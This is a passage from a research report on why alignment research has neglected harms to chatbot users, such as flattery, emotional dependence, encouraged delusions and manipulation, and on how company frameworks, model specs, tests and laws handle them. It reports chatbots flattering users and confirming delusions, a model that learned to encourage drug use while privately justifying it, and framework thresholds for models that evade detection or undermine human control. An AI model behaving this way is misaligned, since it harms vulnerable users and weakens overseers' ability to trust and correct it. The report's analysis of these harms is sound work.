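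An earlier classification seems to show even less research on these harms. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about improving human feedback, and another 24% tried to work out what a model's internal calculations mean. None of the categories covers harms to users, but the review included only research on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents, so most studies of emotional dependence would not have qualified. Under the closest category, "honest AI", they list three papers and mention chatbots that tell people what they want to hear. Some research on loss of control was just as scarce, with three papers on power seeking and none on how to control a model that may be misaligned.

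*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) reports similar results from a search of the 2025 proceedings of leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. Of about 18,000 papers, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 concerned threats to people's thinking or mental health. The search found only two papers on addiction and none on people losing skills.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 as safety research. Only 1.1% of these studied people, and 0.8% used evidence from systems that the public was already using. The abstracts of 11.3% mentioned some harm to people or social groups, even if only in one sentence. This last share is low partly because Silva counted work on misalignment, misuse and loss of control as safety, and put research on harms to people in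 a separate class, AI ethics.

There are signs that research on these harms is growing. As the field expanded, the number of safety papers that mention harm to people rose from about 17 in 2020–22 to about 229 in 2023–25, though their share of all safety papers hardly changed, from 10.6% to 11.3%. A paper can mention a harm without studying it, however, and Silva's categories do not show how many of these papers were about manipulation or dependence. Several of the largest studies of harms to users, including the analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, also appeared too late to be included in the earlier counts.

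### Neglected by whom?

Other disciplines have studied these subjects far more than alignment research has. Human factors researchers and psychologists were already studying misplaced trust and computers that flatter their users in the 1990s. The *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a database of findings about people and AI, draws on 1,154 papers from 2021 and 8,743 from 2025. Trust is its third most frequent subject, after AI assistance and people's age.

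Many of these papers are about whether people find a tool useful or intend to use it, so the total is a poor measure of how many studied harm. It does show that thousands of researchers a year are willing and able to study people who use AI. The neglect is mainly among alignment researchers and at the conferences where most technical AI research appears. An explanation therefore has to show why interest in the subject did not spread to the people who work on how models are trained.

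### What companies gain from engagement

The usual commercial explanation is that companies profit when people keep using their products, so they have little reason to investigate whether continued use harms those people. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, provides the best evidence for this.

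In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial, because until then staff had cared mainly about whether their research impressed people. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important measure, and four employees said it counted in favour of the flattering GPT-4o update. That October, after OpenAI released a safer model, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the new version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says it tracks whether people return as a sign that the product is useful.

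This is good evidence that engagement influenced OpenAI's products. It is weaker evidence that it influenced research, since none of these decisions involved stopping a study. OpenAI had helped run the four-week trial with MIT, which found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it. OpenAI probably would not have published that finding if it had been determined to avoid bad news.

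Nathan Lambert, whom the AI Disclosures Project quotes, does not think commercial motives explain even the flattering update. He thinks it was an honest technical mistake by a company whose culture values useful answers over engagement. Strauss replies that competition for market share still explains why OpenAI released the update so quickly despite conflicting test results. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can make an honest mistake about what its users want, and competition can leave it less time to notice.

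Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour safety research that protects their reputation, satisfies regulators or makes their products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make models much more helpful, which may be why it attracted so many papers. Research on sycophancy is less certain to benefit a company, because users may like a less sycophantic model less. But these incentives can change. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and it had begun to search conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm. Chalkidis and Søgaard also argue that companies work first on risks that the law covers, such as discrimination and illegal content, although they say their list of causes is based heavily on their own perception.

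University research is evidence against the commercial explanation. Universities earn nothing when people spend longer with a chatbot, yet Strauss and colleagues found that universities and companies each devoted about 0.4% of their papers to sycophancy, persuasion and similar subjects. If profit were the main obstacle, universities should have studied these subjects much more than companies did.

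These harms may have received less research because companies set the agenda for the whole field. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that academics follow industry because it has the money, the computing power and much of the talent. Citation counts give this some support, since the average company paper on generative AI had 78 citations and the average university paper had 22. But citations measure influence in general, so they do not show that academics would have studied emotional dependence if companies had done so first.

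### Who holds the conversations

Companies can see what people ask their chatbots, how the chatbots respond and whether people come back. Outsiders have only press reports, a few public collections of conversations and whatever users volunteer. In research on delusions, for example, Moore and colleagues worked from the chat histories of 19 people, while Anthropic's researchers could sample more than a million conversations.

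Some questions are almost impossible to answer without a company's help. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15%, or about 1.2 million people, seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Universities could not have produced these estimates and cannot check them.

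Strauss and colleagues suggest tiers of access. Verified academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records. The proposal would also protect companies from some legal liability, because their lawyers are most reluctant to release the records that reveal harm to users.

However, companies that have the data do not always look for these harms. OpenAI held all of ChatGPT's conversations in early 2025, but its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Many experiments also need no company data. Cheng and colleagues recruited participants to discuss a quarrel with a chatbot, which other researchers could have done years earlier. Lack of access convincingly explains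 why outsiders don't know how common these harms are, but it explains less of the shortage of experiments.

### What it costs to study people

A study of emotional dependence may need hundreds of participants for several weeks, while researchers can run a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) in hours.

For Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics answered a survey about the barriers to research with human participants, and 17 gave interviews. One had planned a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI that would have cost about $300,000, and had to give it up after losing a grant. Another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. Survey respondents rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal):

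| Barrier | All respondents | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Difficulty finding participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Ethics review | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Most respondents found ethics review a fairly minor obstacle, though people often blame it. Technical researchers found it more of a problem, perhaps because fewer of them had been through it. Many companies and non-profits have a different difficulty because they lack an ethics board of their own. A manager at one non-profit gets around this by funding university students to do the research.

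These ratings are self-reported, and people often cite lack of time as a reason for not doing work they consider less important. Bo and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked researchers how to study four possible harms from AI. Technical researchers showed a weaker preference for human methods than sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with its social setting. For a serious harm that is already happening, sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points above alternatives such as benchmarks, while technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points above. Both groups' preference was weaker for harms that seemed less serious or further off.

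Researchers have good reasons for some of their reluctance. Developers update their models so often that a careful study may describe a product that no longer exists. Several interviewees also thought that existing trials were badly designed or did not measure what they were meant to. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, and they acknowledge that people hostile to human research were probably less likely to take part, so the reluctance may be stronger in the field as a whole.

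### Warnings that did not reach the right people

Harms to users can also go unstudied when the people who notice them do not control what a company researches or releases. OpenAI employees noticed such harms early. In 2020 the company was supplying a language model to Replika, a companion app, and some users became distressed when the app began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested OpenAI's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued about companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack.

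OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not study how its chatbot affected users' emotional wellbeing until after May 2024, when a new voice mode was so lifelike that some outside testers told it they would miss it. Krueger said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

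Steven Adler, who also worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, later examined the conversations that fed Allan Brooks's delusion. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent to Brooks. Yet when Brooks wrote to the company about severe psychological harm, its support staff explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He wrote again and received a general message about the mistakes chatbots make. His third, more detailed report also got no response that addressed what had happened.

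Adler thinks that support teams need the staff and training to recognise such reports. Closer contact between teams would also have given researchers an early source of cases. But poor communication was only part of the problem. In the Replika debate, some employees knew about the risk but argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI also released the flattering update despite doubts from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. In both cases people heard the warning but disagreed about priorities, and reorganising the teams might not have resolved that.

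All this evidence comes from one company, and much of it from people who spoke anonymously or had left the company. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its release process. This shows that a company could have started earlier, but not whether Anthropic did so because it was better organised.

### Founding problems and habits of method

Alignment research also inherited problems that hardly involve users. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to philosophical worries about superintelligence, which the 2016 paper that Christiano co-wrote turned into five technical problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing reward hacking, supervising systems on tasks that are hard to check, exploring safely, and coping with unfamiliar situations. A researcher could work on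 any of these without asking how a chatbot changes the person who uses it. Strauss and colleagues add that people who fear an autonomous AI naturally treat the model as the source of danger and so study it in isolation.

Funding and training can keep such habits going. Bo and colleagues point to grant programmes from OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute that asked mainly for technical alignment research, and to fellowships that teach newcomers the field's existing methods. Students depend especially on their supervisors. One student, whose adviser cared only about better benchmark results, planned to "shoehorn in" the subjects they thought important while making the work look like an ordinary AI thesis. Another avoided human studies for fear that colleagues who work on theory would dismiss them as "woman" research. This is changing a little, and an interviewee who reviews grant applications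 had noticed more support for research on AI's social effects.

Silva found few safety papers on catastrophe, which suggests that fear of it does not decide what researchers study. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were about controlling untrustworthy models, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities or preventing biological attacks. Nearly three-quarters were about interpreting models, attacking them to find faults or training them to behave better. This work has the practical advantage that a researcher can usually do it with a model and a computer. Almost 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements.

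Many people study the inside of models because they fear catastrophe, and a good deal of alignment research never appears at conferences. Even so, the numbers are some evidence that researchers' habits of method, as well as their beliefs about risk, affect which problems they study. A researcher who has learned to run benchmarks will tend to choose problems that benchmarks can address, and emotional dependence is hard to measure with a benchmark.

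Silva offers a harsher explanation, that what the field considers a catastrophe reflects whose suffering its researchers take seriously. Only 8 of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. But these numbers would also be low if safety researchers had simply left discrimination to AI ethics, and readers cannot tell from the abstracts which motive the researchers had.

### The gap between safety and ethics

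Harms to users might have seemed to belong in AI ethics, which studies discrimination, privacy and accountability. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers in the two fields from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. A few people connected the fields, with the best-connected 1% of authors appearing on 58% of the shortest chains of collaborators from one field to the other.

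The second figure is weaker evidence of a divide than it seems. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the same share was 52.9%, because a few well-connected people dominate most networks. The division into two camps is also rather crude because it depends on keywords, and about half of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

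In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,536 AI safety and AI ethics papers on how far each engaged with the other field and combined that field's ideas with those of its own. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers made a serious attempt to connect the two fields, and 32 attacked the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, which seems too strong for most of these papers. Someone who writes about a better way to train a model may have no reason to discuss ethics, and most papers in any field ignore neighboring fields.

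AI ethics had largely passed over these harms too, so more collaboration between the two fields would not necessarily have helped users much. Silva sorted 4,226 ethics papers into 20 topics. Fairness and discrimination accounted for 42% and privacy and surveillance for 23%, and no topic was specifically about manipulation, overtrust or emotional dependence. Chalkidis and Søgaard also checked a leading ethics conference and found mainly concerns about misinformation and factual errors. Safety researchers could assume that ethics researchers were dealing with harms to people, but ethics researchers concentrated on unfair treatment of groups, so harms such as a lonely person growing too fond of a chatbot fit neither agenda well.

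### What is documented and what is only plausible

The strongest evidence is for practical obstacles. Researchers report lacking the time and money to study people, and outsiders cannot measure how common these harms are without the companies' records. Reporting also documents that OpenAI rewarded engagement and that early warnings from its staff led to little research, but it is a guess that this holds across the industry.

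Alignment researchers plausibly study users less because of their field's origins and its distance from other disciplines, but nobody has shown this directly. The best argument for this explanation is that interface researchers publish thousands of studies a year, even though they also have to pay participants and have no special access to ChatGPT's logs. So something besides cost and data must be holding alignment researchers back, and differences in training and in what colleagues reward are obvious candidates. A funder could learn more by offering alignment researchers enough money and data for human studies and seeing how many apply.

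## How current safety rules and testing treat these harms

Developers now write rules against harming users and test for some of these harms before release. Most of this work is done outside their safety frameworks, the published documents that set out which severe risks a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. This matters because a framework can require a company to hold back a model.

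### Persuasion in OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI (2023) introduced its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December to protect against catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models. It tracked four risks, which were persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. OpenAI rated each risk from low to critical and would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards. A model would rate critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low for the other three risks.

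The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The last column below applies them to gradual harms to users, which OpenAI does not do:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Do gradual harms to users meet it? |
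|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Partly. Individual tragedies are well documented, but a path to thousands of them is not |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Partly. Tests can detect flattery, but not what months of it do to someone |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only if harms to many separate people count together |
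| Net new | An outcome nobody could achieve at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Debatable. Flattery is old, but flattering millions of people individually used to be impossible |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can repair | Usually not, though a death is irreversible |

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria but did not say which ones it failed. The last criterion excludes most slow harms almost by definition. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot over several months does not feel the damage at once, and friends or a therapist may still be able to help. People who want alignment research to concentrate on irreversible catastrophes would probably find this filter sensible. OpenAI says it set a high bar for a similar reason, to make sure the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

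The company also said it would address persuasion in other ways. It bars political campaigns and lobbyists from using its tools, investigates influence operations and studies how its models affect people's emotional wellbeing. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its work on standards and state laws for labeling the origin of digital content. Such labels can expose a faked photograph, but they don't protect users from a chatbot that flatters them in private conversations.

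In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, finds this argument unconvincing. He accepts that society has to deal with milder forms of persuasion, but he does not believe any response from society could cope with a model able to convince almost anyone of almost anything, even if people knew it was coming. He also thinks a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. He put OpenAI's reasoning to o3, one of the company's own models, and got the reply that it was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and that persuasion should be brought back at least as a subject of research. The reply is weak evidence, since chatbots tend to agree with the person asking.

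OpenAI could have made persuasion a "research category" and committed itself to developing better tests. Its 2025 framework uses these categories for risks that don't meet the five criteria but deserve more work. OpenAI included five such risks, among them nuclear and radiological threats, which it said nobody could study fully without access to classified information.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that some outside experts praised the new framework's clearer categories, while others criticised it for dropping persuasion. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who later examined Allan Brooks's conversations, objected that it no longer required testing of fine-tuned models, but said he was glad overall to see an update.

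Nine days after publishing the framework, OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. The old persuasion category would probably not have stopped it, because persuasion tests measure how well a model changes people's minds, and a flattering model mostly confirms what they already think.

### How manipulation came back

OpenAI began covering manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the requirements of a Californian law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework, which still excludes persuasion, as the foundation of its approach. The company therefore seems to have responded to legal pressure rather than changed its mind about how dangerous manipulation is.

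The new framework defines harmful manipulation as a risk that stems from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion or undermine democracy. The list is not exhaustive, so the definition could extend to private conversations. But it seems to exclude a chatbot that confirms a user's delusion because training rewarded agreement, since neither the chatbot nor anyone behind it is acting strategically.

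OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. For each of the other three risks in the document, it describes three tiers of increasing danger. For example, a model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it can reliably evade detection across many kinds of test. Manipulation has no tiers, so OpenAI hasn't promised to respond to any test result for it. OpenAI also doesn't estimate the probability or severity of manipulation, though it does for the other three risks. It calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory too but wrote them anyway, so a lack of knowledge can't fully explain why manipulation has none.

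The company would rather monitor its models after release than test them for manipulation beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, because investigators usually recognise them by their networks of fake accounts, and no test of an unreleased model can reveal who will misuse it. The argument is much weaker for flattering users or encouraging their delusions, because these are tendencies of the model itself and developers can test for them before release.

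The framework's idea of severe harm also makes it hard for slow damage to count. OpenAI gives the example of a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, "arising from a single incident". These figures follow California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. They are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, but the single-incident condition excludes harm that accumulates across many people. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides in a year, the total would exceed 50, but each incident would involve only one death.

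The same is true of money. OpenAI has estimated that about 560,000 of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ChatGPT had caused each of them to lose $2,000 in wages or bad investments:

560,000 × $2,000 = $1.12 billion

The total exceeds the threshold, but the largest single loss would be $2,000. A lawyer might argue that releasing a faulty update to hundreds of millions of people is one incident. OpenAI also presents the figures as an example rather than a limit, so it could choose to count cumulative harm, but it has not committed to doing so.

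California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer fails to follow its own framework. The threat of a fine makes companies' promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little where they are unsure of success. For example, a company might commit only to keep exploring a subject, because that commitment is hard to break.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), this was because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the framework, which mostly dated from 2023. The immediate concerns were the breach of Hugging Face and the hacking ability of a forthcoming model. OpenAI also promised stronger monitoring and earlier use of alignment and security safeguards, but none of the changes it described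 concerned manipulation.

Between early October and 9 November, the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page included new rules for model behaviour and new protections for teenagers, but not the rewrite. In September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its newest practices, which include written, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

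OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides the dangers of released models into misuse and misalignment. If flattery counts as misalignment, the safeguards for released models should apply to it, but if misalignment covers only a model's hidden aims, flattery may fall outside both categories.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google has gone further than OpenAI by giving manipulation its own threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it in September, and version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would probably cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Like OpenAI, Google calls its work on manipulation exploratory.

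A model that reaches the threshold needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that Google has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google may release the model only after an internal body accepts that argument, so manipulation can in principle block a release. But the threshold is high. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the company's critical thresholds, although in Google DeepMind's experiments the model was better than written cards at changing people's minds about investments.

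Google classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning that "threat actors" use a model's abilities to cause harm. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) also presents the company's research as a study of how people might misuse AI. The framework has a separate section on misalignment, but its threshold concerns models stealthy enough to undermine human control. The model that learned from simulated users to encourage drug use would be hard to place in either category, because nobody had instructed it to manipulate anyone and it did not try to escape its developers' control.

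Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework introduced lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. They could suit emotional dependence or widespread flattery, which rarely cause a catastrophe but can affect many people. So far Google has set these thresholds only for weapons of mass destruction and misalignment, though it says it may add others.

Google also considers speed when it recommends how well companies should protect models from theft. It argues that manipulation does harm more slowly than other threats and that society can defend itself, so the benefits of very expensive security would not justify the harm to innovation. This reasoning makes sense for theft, but it would be misleading as a general guide to how serious manipulation is, because people can defend themselves against slow harm only if they notice it.

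Google also allows itself to conclude that its model adds little risk if a rival has released one with similar abilities and weaker safeguards. Every company could reason this way about a common fault like flattery, and none would have to improve. OpenAI has a comparable rule for the risks it tracks, but to use it, OpenAI must publicly announce that it is relaxing its safeguards and keep them stronger than its rival's.

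An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the lower thresholds and stronger security as improvements but finds that the framework still depends on Google's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. This is a bigger problem for manipulation than for most risks, because assessing it depends heavily on which contexts Google considers high-stakes and how much influence it considers substantial.

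In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but said that nobody yet understood the capability well enough for the company to make commitments about it.

The table compares how OpenAI's and Google's frameworks have treated manipulation:

| Framework | Place of manipulation | Defined threshold | Could it block a release? |
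|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Persuasion is one of four tracked risks | Yes | Yes, at a high rating |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI handles persuasion elsewhere | No | Not under this framework |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Mainly influence operations and election interference | No | Only if OpenAI judges the overall risk unacceptable |
| Google, April 2026 | Misuse by third parties | Yes, exploratory | Yes, unless Google accepts the remaining risk |

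### Rules for ordinary conversations

Harms to users are much more prominent in the documents that describe how models should behave day to day. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) tells models to support people's relationships with others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Its "red lines", the company's firmest commitments, also rule out using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

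In March 2026 OpenAI said that the Spec commits it to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This directly addresses the charge that chatbots exploit people's attention. But OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and only months earlier it had set a target of 5% more daily users. Outsiders would need evidence about users' lives, beyond how often they return, to check whether OpenAI keeps this commitment.

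OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a version based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that a model supports human agency when it leaves people better able to understand a problem and decide for themselves what to do about it. A caring model considers the situation of everyone its work affects, respects the customs of the setting or profession, and works dependably.

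OpenAI's Model Spec addresses whose wants an AI should serve. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI rejects a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what somebody really wants, which it considers paternalistic. The model should consider how the person might respond to missing information or a chance to reflect. If someone is about to send an angry email they may regret, the model can mention this, but it must not treat its own prediction as the person's decision.

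Under this rule, if Alice had asked an assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food and later asked it for fast food, it could remind her of her earlier wish and then place the order. That is a fair compromise for most adults because it respects both their earlier and their current wishes, but it depends on the person's ability to reconsider. Someone deep in a delusion may dismiss every reminder, and a model that always gives way would offer them little protection.

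Under another new part of the Spec, models should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what people intend. This could help a model detect that a user's theory has grown stranger each week. It could also make flattery worse, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately more often when they had a profile of the user. OpenAI would have to measure both effects to know whether the instruction protects people.

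Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is similar in substance to the old one. He complains that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when values conflict. He also regrets that OpenAI removed instructions to love humanity and be curious, which the company regarded as matters of style. His complaint about the examples matters more for users' safety. Hardly anyone disputes that a model should be both caring and honest, but developers need guidance for cases where the two conflict, such as when a lonely person asks for comfort that would mislead them.

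Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining values and describing a good character than on rules. It tells Claude not to flatter people, and not to encourage them to use it or rely on it more than is good for them. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it but should also help them find other sources of support.

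The constitution also gives Claude a simple test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable telling them about, something has probably gone wrong. The test is good at catching hidden tactics such as false urgency, but it would be less useful against a model that sincerely misjudges what is good for its user. For example, the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment that privately justified its harmful advice as good for the user might have been willing to explain itself.

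Published rules do not guarantee good behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet the new Spec and is looking for training methods that would help, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, finds significant gaps between the rules and the models' behaviour, and cites the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users as an example. Published rules do give outsiders a standard for judging a company, which is harder to do when its intentions are secret.

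### Tests before and after release

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said this would apply even if trials with users looked good or it could not measure the problem precisely. But OpenAI did not set a score that would require it to block a launch, so the decision remains a matter of judgement, as it was when the company overruled its testers that April.

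In October 2025, OpenAI also expanded its standard safety tests for new models to cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide. On difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an automated grader judged that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

That is a large improvement on a test that hardly existed a year earlier. OpenAI chose the conversations to be hard, so the score does not estimate how often ordinary ones go wrong. The company also decided what counted as good behaviour. The grader examined only the model's replies, so the score cannot show whether users became less dependent.

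Anthropic's test results depend heavily on how the conversation starts. Its reports on new models include scores for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions, and both fell substantially in its late-2025 models. That December it published a harder test, in which its models had to take over real conversations that had already gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

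Anthropic thinks these results reflect a trade-off between warmth and pushback, since it had trained Haiku to disagree more and found that the model could sometimes overdo this. The test was deliberately unfair because the models had to continue from another model's bad replies. Still, a chatbot faces much the same problem when a user's delusion has been growing for weeks. Anthropic had already released all three models when it published the scores, and it did not withdraw them. It treated the results as something to improve, whereas a model that crossed a threshold for biological weapons would have needed extra safeguards before release.

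Companies choose their own tests, so outside checks are valuable. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families, tested OpenAI's product for teenagers extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. Later that month OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers, though the criticism may not have prompted them. The group tested the product after teenagers had access to it. Mandatory independent audits before release, which Cheng and colleagues recommend for sycophancy, would find such failures earlier.

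### What the law requires

The European Union has the most direct law against manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

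Unlike OpenAI's framework, the Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time. It also states that a company need not have intended the harm. The ban is still hard to apply to a chatbot that learned to flatter users during training. Lawyers can argue about whether such flattery is "purposefully" manipulative, and a user who welcomed it may struggle to prove that they would have chosen differently without it. As in Google DeepMind's experiments, it is easier to show that a system influenced people than that it left them worse off.

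The Act places further duties on developers of the most capable models, who can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It defines harmful manipulation as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, and it specifically mentions long exchanges in which people cannot tell that something is influencing them. Such exchanges are closer to Kirk and colleagues' concerns than OpenAI's examples of election interference are, but the definition still concerns large-scale influence, so one person's dependence on an AI companion would not qualify.

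In the United States, the most specific rules are state laws on companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of these chatbots to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California introduced similar duties in January 2026, with extra protection for users the operator knows are minors, such as regular suggestions to take a break. People harmed when a company breaks the California law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

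The duty to respond to suicidal thoughts addresses a documented danger, since chatbots in the chat histories Moore and colleagues studied sometimes encouraged self-harm. The reminders that users are talking to a machine rest on a weaker assumption, that people come to harm because they forget this. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, flattery worked just as well on people who believed an AI had written it. Suggesting a break may help more because it interrupts the conversation, but legislators could find out only by comparing users who receive these suggestions with users who don't.

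Federal regulators have so far mainly used their powers to gather information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. The commission asked how the companies test for harm before and after release and how they make money from users' engagement. Such an order is not an accusation of lawbreaking, but it lets the commission obtain records that university researchers cannot demand. The commission could use those records to show how common these harms are.

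### How far practice has widened

In practice, the large developers already treat harms to users as part of making a model behave well. Their teams that write rules against flattery and train models to follow them use much the same methods as other alignment researchers. OpenAI describes the Model Spec update as part of its work on aligning models with human values. The change that Kirk and colleagues called for has begun in this respect, although tests still examine what models say much more often than what happens to the people who use them.

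Safety frameworks have changed much less. They treat manipulation mainly as something propagandists and other hostile users do with a model, and they have no threshold for a model that slowly harms people when nobody intends to deceive them. Those who want to focus on catastrophes may think that frameworks should cover the worst dangers and ordinary product testing should cover the rest. That division would be easier to accept if the ordinary tests had firm limits. For instance, a company could announce in advance how often a model may confirm a user's delusion in long conversations before the company has to delay the release.
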